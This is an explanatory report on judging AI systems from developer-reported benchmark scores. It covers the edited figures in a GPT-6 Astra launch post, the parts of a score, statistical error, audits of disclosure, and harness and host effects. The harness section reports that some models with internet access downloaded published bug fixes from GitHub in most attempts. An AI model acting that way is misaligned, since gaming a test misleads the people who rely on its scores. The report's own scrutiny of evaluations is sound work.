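# Choosing among AI systems when most of the evidence comes from their developers

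## What a developer's reported score is made of

Organisations that buy AI systems usually compare them by test results, and most of the results they can find come from the firms that built the systems. A developer-reported, or first-party, result is one that the organisation building or selling the system produced and published. A third-party result comes from anyone else, regardless of who paid for the work. The most common test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers publish benchmark scores in launch announcements and in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks.

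Companies, public bodies and evaluators all have to act on these figures. A company must decide which system to use for a given task, and whether a new version is worth its price and the trouble of switching. A public body makes the same choice with public money, often for narrower products such as licence plate readers or hospital software that predicts which patients will get worse. It must also decide whether to apply the system to people who had no say in choosing it. Evaluators, which include institutes, research groups and testing firms that examine other people's systems, must decide which claims to check, under what conditions, and how to publish comparable results.

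### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contained about forty rows of scores for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and models from Anthropic and Google. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several figures had changed within hours, some of them twice.

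| Figure in OpenAI's post | 2:23 p.m., 3 September | About 5:20 p.m., 3 September | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
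| ExploitBench, recent software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6% throughout, so for some hours its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 looked about twice as large as it had at lunchtime. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, had changed before publication, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo to 99.9% in the public post. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the benchmark, had also measured 99.9%, but with a particularly powerful harness (the software around a model during a test). Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard harness.

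An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model checkpoint, harness and run, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more critical. They said that a company can very quickly re-run its evaluations under different conditions, and that better numbers help its marketing. They also complained that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omitted even the number of items. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, because the checkpoint, harness and grading are all still changing in the days before a launch. Chen wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revise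 a figure.

The edits were more mixed than the technology site TNW concluded in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which said they mostly favoured Astra. The halved hallucination rate and the rivals' lower mathematics scores made Astra look better, but Sol's doubled ExploitBench score did not, and two Anthropic models also gained on a health benchmark. The figures kept changing after the article was published. By 5 September the post again listed Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, and in a Lithuanian version from 10 September OpenAI listed an older Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, at 90.2%, where the English page had given 87.8%.

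Nobody has shown that OpenAI invented any of these numbers, and each may well be the correct result of some run of some test. A buyer does not need to settle the motive, and it is more useful to know what can differ between runs.

### The parts of a score

A benchmark score depends on at least seven things: the model version, the test set, the metric, the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the grader. OpenAI's footnotes to the Astra post illustrate nearly all of them.

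Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the version they test may differ from the one they sell. On two benchmarks in the post, OpenAI took the scores for Anthropic's Fable from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. A company's comparison figures for its own older models can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that such figures may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from those published at release.

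A benchmark's test set can change over time. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains FrontierMath, released a second version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest tier now has 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. The three figures for Fable 5.1 correspond exactly to 36, 32 and 34 problems solved, so the fall of nearly ten points represents four fewer problems solved. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, which is relevant when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic on this test.

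The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, because longer answers tend to score higher. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score drops from 68.2 to 64.7. Metrics for "hallucination" differ more, so two very different rates can both be right. The wording of OpenAI's post suggests that its 4.2% counts misleading claims by the model about its own capabilities. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, asks models factual questions and counts how often they answer wrongly when they could have declined. On launch day, its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for Sol.

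The harness determines which tools a model can use, what it remembers and how many steps it may take. Epoch AI says the choice of harness affects scores more than any other choice in tests where a model acts over many steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the foundation now publishes two results. The first comes from a standard harness that gives every model the same minimal interface, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, so that results can be compared between companies. The second comes from a harness that turns on the memory features the model's developer designed, and shows how well the model does with them.

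Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much computation a model spends on an answer. A line under OpenAI's table reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels. With OpenAI's memory features, the highest level scored 98.6%, the figure in the embargoed draft, while a lower level called "high" scored 99.9%, the figure in the public post. OpenAI therefore most likely replaced the score from one run with the best of the six, following its stated rule.

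The number of attempts matters most where failures are common. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. The four-attempt score is of some use to a customer who can check four answers and keep the one that works, but a customer who lets the system run unattended should look at the first-attempt score.

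The last component is the grader. A short program can mark multiple-choice answers, and coding benchmarks run the model's code against tests, but open-ended answers usually need another language model as the judge. Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can change the score considerably. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade Anthropic's models on the health benchmark.

Ordinary mistakes also affect reported scores. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores in the system card because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. The launch post had given 63.4% on HealthBench Professional and the corrected card gives 64.7%, so the error had probably lowered the score of OpenAI's own model.

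### The model and the product

Most benchmarks test a model rather than the product a buyer receives, which combines the model with standing instructions, tools, safeguards, usage limits and a default effort setting. OpenAI acknowledges that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface (API), and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly.

For some uses, the model a developer tests differs greatly from the product it releases. OpenAI measured Astra's skill at attacking software without production safeguards, but the released version refuses to write working exploits. Its score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, a benchmark of such attacks, therefore measures what an attacker could do with the unprotected model and is a poor guide to how much the product will help an ordinary security team. On other tests, the product does better than the bare model. The OpenAI system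 card includes a test of how often a model causes unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment, while operating workplace software. Without any instruction to ask for approval, Sol did so in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the confirmation policy that users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, which reduced Sol's rate from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

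OpenAI has used the same distinction to defend its choice of harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already work this way, so OpenAI argues that the generic harness understates the performance customers get. This is true for customers who use those products or switch on the same settings, but not for a company that plans to connect the model to its own software without either setting. The argument also does not make the resulting score comparable with a rival's score from the standard harness.

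### The standard error of a score

Even with every condition held fixed, a score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that share, is

√( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

GPQA Diamond is a widely used set of 198 difficult science questions. For a model that scores 85% on it, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score, here from 80% to 90%. The formula treats the 198 questions as a random sample of all the similar questions that could have been asked.

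Many rankings are meaningless because the differences between scores are too small. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on GPQA Diamond with one of OpenAI's open models and got averages from 74% to 80%, but the test is so small that this spread was not statistically significant. In the Astra post, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on the same benchmark. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The true error is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but calculating it requires the results for each question. On the 41 scored problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 87.8% has a standard error of 5 points.

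The missing item count in the hallucination test matters because chance can move the rate more when there are fewer items. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 2 points, and a drop to 2% could easily be chance. With 5,000 items, the standard error is 0.3 points, and chance would be a poor explanation. The rates for Astra and Sol also fell together and later returned together to exactly their old values, which looks more like a switch between two versions of the test, or two ways of scoring it, than noise in separate runs.

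A standard error covers only chance variation, not the shift in score from using a different harness or grader, which can be many times larger.

### How a true number can mislead

A published score can be accurate and still lead a buyer to the wrong system, for three separate reasons.

A developer's reported score may not measure the same thing as a rival's. Two scores are comparable when any difference between them comes from the systems and not from the tests. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW, which had repeated the comparison with Sol without that caveat, later pointed out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement. But the 30.2% for Opus 5 doesn't show what that model can do with better software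 around it, since Nvidia built a harness in which it cleared every level. A fair comparison requires testing the candidates under the same conditions, or finding somebody who has.

Developers can also report scores selectively, by trying several effort levels, runs or model versions and publishing the best result, or by leaving out tests that went badly. OpenAI at least discloses that it reports the highest score, the "maximum at any effort", but it does not say how many runs it chose from. An independent re-run can check a published score but cannot reveal the scores a company withheld.

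A reported score may also fail to predict how the system performs in the buyer's own use. Artificial Analysis found Astra level with Sol on its overall index, at 61, and 75% more expensive per task at the highest effort. The average concealed opposite changes. Astra gained about 80 points on a test of long office projects, on a rating scale like the one used for chess players, and lost about 80 on another test built from tasks in 44 occupations. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a different index, on which Astra leads Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trails it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A firm buying a model to write code and a firm buying one for mathematics could therefore need different rows of the same accurate table. For a hospital or a police force, the relevant row may not exist, because nobody has yet tested the system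 on its patients or its roads.

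## Audits of what developers publish

The easiest way to judge developers' figures is to read what they have published and note what is missing. Five recent studies did this without running any tests, on samples ranging from twelve papers to about 102,000 results. Such audits show whether a reader could check a score, compare it with a rival's or find a second source for it, but not whether the score is right. A developer may write down little about a careful test or document every setting of a flawed one. All five studies concern language models and similar general-purpose systems. For a licence plate reader, the nearest equivalent to the material they examined is the vendor's fact sheet.

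### How often a score has a second source

The largest audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), comes from a research coalition and merged public test results into one database. Anka Reuel, one of its lead authors, is also one of the two Stanford researchers who criticised OpenAI's edits to the Astra post. In June 2026 the database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Because the team converted the output of common testing tools, copied public leaderboards and accepted contributions from other researchers, the database is not a census or a random sample. It overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

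It contains 49,865 pairs of one model and one benchmark. For 98.2% of these pairs, only one party had reported a result.

The party reporting a benchmark result is usually not the developer. Of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, 27 came from OpenAI and 186 from other organisations. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models had only third-party results, 6 had only the developer's, and 12 had both. The developer was the sole source for 15.1% of entries on agentic benchmarks (in which a model acts over many steps with tools), 12.5% on general benchmarks, and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure offers a buyer little reassurance, because it also falls when a developer publishes no safety scores at all.

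The figure of 98.2% probably overstates how many results have only one source. A second result counts as missing if it never reached the database. The software also has to match different names for the same benchmark, and in a hand-checked sample it matched benchmark names correctly only 77.4% of the time. When it misses a match, it counts one pair with two sources as two pairs with one source each. Even so, most published scores clearly have no second measurement that a buyer could easily find.

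### When two sources disagree

Reuel and colleagues count two scores as divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale, which is 5 points for a percentage. They give two very different rates of divergence and describe them as equivalent:

| What they counted | Total | Divergent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party | about 900 | about 65 | 7.2% |
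| Metric groups with scores from more than one organisation | 181 | 94 | 51.9% |

The approximate counts are calculated from the published percentages. A metric group holds the scores that different organisations reported for one model, on the same part of the same benchmark, with the same metric. One pair can contain several groups, so 94 divergent groups can fit into about 65 pairs. The 181 groups can belong to at most 181 pairs, so if they are all the comparable scores in the database, at least 700 of the 900 pairs have no scores to compare. This can happen when one organisation published an overall score and another published a score for only the algebra questions. The lower rate counts all of these pairs as agreeing.

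The higher rate is therefore the better guide to how often two organisations disagree when they publish the same measurement. But it is based on a small number of groups, and the threshold ignores chance. On the 41 scored problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, a difference of three problems exceeds it. Some of the disagreements may also be between scores for different models. The paper's example from MMLU-Pro is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% according to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so a gap that wide may well come from comparing a small version with a large one. Different test conditions are a more plausible explanation for GPT-5's scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, which range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

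Neither rate measures how much developers exaggerate, because both are calculated from the gap between the highest and lowest scores, regardless of who reported them. Only 180 of the roughly 900 pairs have both a developer's result and a third party's, so most of the overlap is between outside organisations. Checking whether developers' scores can be reproduced would require re-running the tests.

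### Whether anyone could repeat the test

An outsider who wants to repeat a test needs its settings. Reuel and colleagues looked for a bare minimum of two: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of an answer. For agentic benchmarks they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agentic result lacked both the plan and the limits. Even a complete entry would not guarantee an exact repetition, because the list leaves out the random seed and the hardware.

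Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than third parties did. In the 180 matched pairs, which each contain a developer-reported and a third-party score for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings and the third parties' entries contained 16.6%. The third parties' reporting was also poor, since 16.6% is what would result if one in six of them gave both settings and the rest gave neither.

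A rate of exactly zero probably partly reflects how the team collected the data. A setting counts as missing if the database has no record of it, even if the developer printed it in a footnote. Third parties often use standard testing tools that can save the settings automatically, while developers tend to publish tables. The safest conclusion is that a buyer who relies on the public databases will almost never find the settings behind a developer's score and will have to search the developer's own documents or ask.

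The same caution applies more strongly to another headline figure, that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of 28 documentation fields filled in. The team took most of this information from automatically generated descriptions, which exist for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, documentation was 93% complete for those with such a description and 11% for those without. The low median therefore mostly reflects how many benchmarks still lack a generated description, and is weak evidence that their creators documented them badly.

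The people who designed the tests never specified some of the missing information about agents. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts with two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not decide which report to cite. The two reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

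They then examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older tests such as MMLU. For each paper and its public code repository, they asked how well it described five things:

- the benchmark's version, question set and grader
- the harness
- the model's settings
- the cost of running the test
- the kinds of failure that occurred.

Each item was scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and the harness item did not apply to the older tests. The agent papers averaged 0.38, and those on the older tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, although two equally accurate systems can differ a hundredfold in cost. None fully specified the harness, mainly because none identified an exact, unalterable copy of the agent's software environment, so two companies can follow the same benchmark's instructions and still run different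 tests.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit was a pilot with a hand-picked sample. They planned to cover fifteen papers but ended with twelve, partly because they could not get enough of the text. They scored two of the twelve from the abstract and repository alone. One person did all the scoring, and some of the decisions are hard to reconcile. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both describe a single attempt per task with the model always choosing its most likely next word, yet SWE-bench received half a point for its settings and AgentBench a full point. Different scoring decisions could easily shift the averages a little, but the zeros for cost are harder to dispute. The audit found many omissions but no false statements about how a test was run.

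### Where rivals' scores come from

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, checked how developers had obtained their rivals' scores in 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developers had re-run all the rival models under one set-up in only 8 reports. In 22, they had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. In the remaining 10, they had done neither, as far as the audit could establish.

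Developers sometimes have to copy scores for a rival's model because they have no access to it. But copied scores may come from a different set-up, and a table that mixes them with fresh scores is especially hard to interpret if the developer does not mark which are which. Re-running every model solves this problem, but the developer still chooses the set-up and usually knows its own model best. Mistral, for instance, re-ran every competitor of its Mistral 7B model through its own evaluation pipeline, so a buyer can treat those scores as results of the same test, but not of a neutral one.

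Only 8 of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party. The audit's list shows that these evaluations are no more common in recent reports. Of the 14 reports from 2020 to 2023, 4 included one, as did 4 of the 26 from 2024 onwards. The standard for inclusion was also low. Mistral qualified by mentioning an independent human evaluation, which is far less than an outside laboratory repeating the whole table.

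Türkoğlu also asked whether developers had tested the design changes they presented as new. Of 73 such claims, 19 were supported by a controlled comparison of the model with and without the change. These comparisons matter greatly to a researcher deciding which idea to adopt, but much less to a buyer, who gets the complete model regardless of which part accounts for its performance.

Türkoğlu sampled from a popular software library for running models, which held 171 language-model designs. Of these, 91 had documentation linking to a paper. Removing duplicates and unsuitable papers left 64, from which Türkoğlu drew a total of 40, choosing at random within each period. The 80 designs without a linked paper, probably the worst documented, could not be selected, and neither could closed products such as GPT-6 Astra. Nine of the reports date from 2020 to 2022, when many releases were research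 projects more than commercial products. The results are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often today's largest companies copy scores.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded each report separately, and a third, from xAI, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation they relied on appeared in the text. On re-running, copying and third-party evaluation, the first two models agreed on 82% to 93% of reports. No human had checked the coding when the study appeared, so the counts of 8, 22 and 8 could each be off by a few.

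### Capabilities, risks and social effects

Companies publish much more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure, using each company's flagship model from the first half of 2025. Six of the questions bear directly on test results:

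| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluations, run before release and published with it | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability evaluations | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Risk evaluations, run before release and published with it | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk evaluations | 1 |
| Outside parties under contract to evaluate risks | 5 |

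The four companies that met the criterion for risk evaluations were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Some of the other nine may also have tested for risks, because a company failed if it kept its results private or published them only after launch. A buyer who has to decide at launch cannot tell these cases from a company that ran no tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report more on capabilities than on risks because capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could expose its maker to lawsuits.

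The zero for overlap makes nearly every capability score harder to interpret. If a model's training data included test questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination, the model may be remembering answers it could not have worked out. No company in the index published enough for a reader to judge how much contamination had raised its scores.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies chosen for their prominence. Seven submitted reports, and the team compiled reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the scores by nearly ten points on average. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher than those whose reports the team compiled. The total score therefore depends on a company's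 willingness to work with the index as well as its ordinary openness.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. The team had replaced or rewritten all but nine of the questions, making several stricter, and scored a different group of companies. The answers to individual questions are more useful to a buyer than the total or its trend.

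In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored each source on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for an evaluation with enough detail to interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties averaged 2.64.

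Much of that gap comes from how the team found its sources. It gathered developers' reports by model, so a report that ignored privacy scored 0 for privacy. It found third-party papers by searching for each subject by name and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so outside research that didn't cover privacy was left out of the privacy comparison rather than scored 0. The figures support the claim that some models have had detailed outside evaluations, but not that the typical model has. The team also found that outsiders concentrate on the best-known models, especially American ones. It scored only how much detail a source gave, not whether the method was sound.

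This problem does not affect changes over time in developers' own reports, since the team collected all of them in the same way. The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Scores for reporting on bias also fell within several companies, including Meta, which described its tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest. The quarterly averages for bias are more erratic, falling to a low of 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 and rising to 1.09 a year later, and some quarters contain only a few models.

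Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that build models and heard that these choices are often deliberate. One company representative said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs to avoid looking bad. The interviewees were recruited for their direct involvement and cannot represent the industry, but their accounts fit the decline in the published reports. They also suggest that a buyer can change what a developer discloses by making the information a condition of purchase.

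On some subjects, buyers have little to rely on except what developers publish. An outside researcher with access to a model can test it for bias, but cannot work out from its answers who labelled the training data, what they earned or how much electricity the training used. Only about 8% of the developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and third parties published almost nothing about them.

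## What changes when the same model is tested differently

An unreported setting matters to a buyer only if changing it would change the score. Researchers can check this by keeping the model fixed, changing one part of the test and running it again. Some changes make little difference, while others move a score by tens of points.

### Prompts and sampling settings

Multiple-choice tests leave the least room for variation, because everyone uses the same questions and answers. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond. Only two of them tell the model to think step by step, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.0. Varying such settings produced the spread from 74% to 80% mentioned earlier, but repeated runs of a single program varied about as much. Developers' own GPQA Diamond scores also match those from independent runs, so a buyer can usually ignore the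 wording of the prompt for a recent reasoning model on a test like this.

Prompts mattered more for older models. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* examines a table OpenAI used to present GPT-4o in 2024. The table listed GPT-4o at 88.7% on the knowledge test MMLU, with a prompt that made it reason in steps, next to rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, and its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4.

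### The harness

Much larger gaps appear when a model acts over many steps. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. On another leaderboard, the same model's score varied by up to nearly 48 points depending on the harness.

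Most of these comparisons rest on one run of each combination, but scores also change when the same test is repeated. To measure both kinds of change, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses: Claude Code, the open product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They divided SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest tasks and 447 others, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

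On the hardest tasks, switching the harness typically reversed 13% of results, from pass to fail or the other way. Rerunning the same harness also reversed 13%, and switching the model reversed 26%. Many reversals cancelled out, so the overall scores moved less. No harness was consistently best. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models, although Claude Code sends the model about twenty times as much fixed text at every step.

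The experiment also showed how a single run can falsely suggest a harness effect. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Some effects were too large to dismiss in this way, but they depended on the model:

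| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, larger set | 78% | 79% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set (average of two runs) | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hardest tasks (average of two runs) | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 tasks from the larger set | 95% | 93% | 93% |

OpenCode's poor result with Qwen probably comes from a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, though too few to be statistically conclusive. OpenCode was the best harness for DeepSeek, so a DeepSeek customer who avoided it because of the Qwen result would have chosen a worse harness.

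In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Across three harnesses, scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for a third model, Inkling. The harness had a greater effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in the Pi harness. In Liu and Han's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks.

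Earlier studies probably found larger gaps in scores for several reasons. Stronger models seem to depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Part of that smaller range comes from mixing two versions of the model. A poor connection between harness and benchmark can also be mistaken for a poor harness. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

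A harness with web tools could also beat one without them only because the model can look up the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models could use the internet, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from the code-hosting site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

The recent coding results do not extend to every kind of work. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, in which changing the harness changed a single model's score by up to 28 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different harnesses, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites. The second estimate is very uncertain,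 ranging from almost 0 to 0.58.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 banking cases governed by conduct rules. One Qwen model was the most compliant of the four in a harness with a reviewing step, at 93.6%, and the least compliant when it could reach the bank's policy only through search, at 82.1%. The difference between those two scores was statistically significant, but the exact ranking of the four models was uncertain. A bank that saw only one of these results might choose or reject the model depending on which one it saw.

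### The interface and the host

The harness reaches the model through a programming interface, and the choice of interface can also affect the score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when using its newer interface instead of the older format that most providers support. Minimax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the older format on tau-bench, a test of customer service. Both companies measured their own products and have a reason to steer customers towards their own interfaces. The differences plausibly arise because some interfaces lose the model's earlier reasoning between steps, which OpenAI also blamed for its low scores in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness.

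With an open-weight model, the buyer must also choose a host, since many companies run the same model and sell access to it. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst. Some hosts returned errors or empty replies, and others cut answers off before their advertised limits. One route to Amazon's service dropped the effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same.

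Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, so the lowest scores reflect unreliable service as well as worse answers. This is sensible for comparing hosts, but it can understate the model's ability. Hosts also handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than an established model, so independent scores from the days after a launch deserve extra caution.

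Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, propose scoring the serving route instead of the model's name. A route includes the host, its limits and the numerical precision at which it runs the model. They tested the same open model on 128 office tasks through two hosts, and it scored 26.12 out of 100 on the first and 62.25 on the second. They later found that the first host accepted only four images per request, while the test could require thirteen. The second capped answers at 32,768 tokens, although its advertised maximum was 262,144.

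The image limit can explain at most 28.6 points of the 36.1-point gap between the hosts, because the two groups of tasks that depend on it make up two sevenths of the total score. Stenstrom and colleagues tested each host only once, so they cannot say how much of the remainder was chance.

Their remedy is to run ten checks before the test begins, such as sending thirteen images or requesting a very long answer. If a host fails a check, they report that it could not run the test instead of giving the model a zero. The three researchers, who work for the software company Iterate.ai, keep the tasks secret, so outsiders cannot verify the scores. But a buyer can easily repeat the checks with a few requests.

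Stenstrom and colleagues also argue that a closed model has no score of its own, because outside evaluators don't control the precision and limits its developer sets when running it. If so, comparing an open model with a closed one always means comparing two services. This is inconvenient for researchers studying models, but much less so for buyers, who are choosing a service anyway.

### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

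GPT-6 Astra's two launch-day hallucination rates, 4.2% from OpenAI and 51% from Artificial Analysis, come from different formulas. As far as OpenAI's brief description allows, these are:

- **OpenAI:** answers with a misleading claim ÷ all answers tested
- **Artificial Analysis:** wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The second definition comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions, and leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed the test to penalise guessing, which ordinary accuracy scores encourage by treating a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance. In November 2026 the firm measured a rate of 59% for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its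 answers.

Readers can calculate how often a model was wrong overall from two other published figures. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, and the AA-Omniscience Index is, in effect, that percentage minus the percentage answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, so it got 67 − 43 = 24% of the questions wrong. The remaining 9% were partial answers or questions it declined. Its hallucination rate was therefore 24 / (24 + 9), or about 73%.

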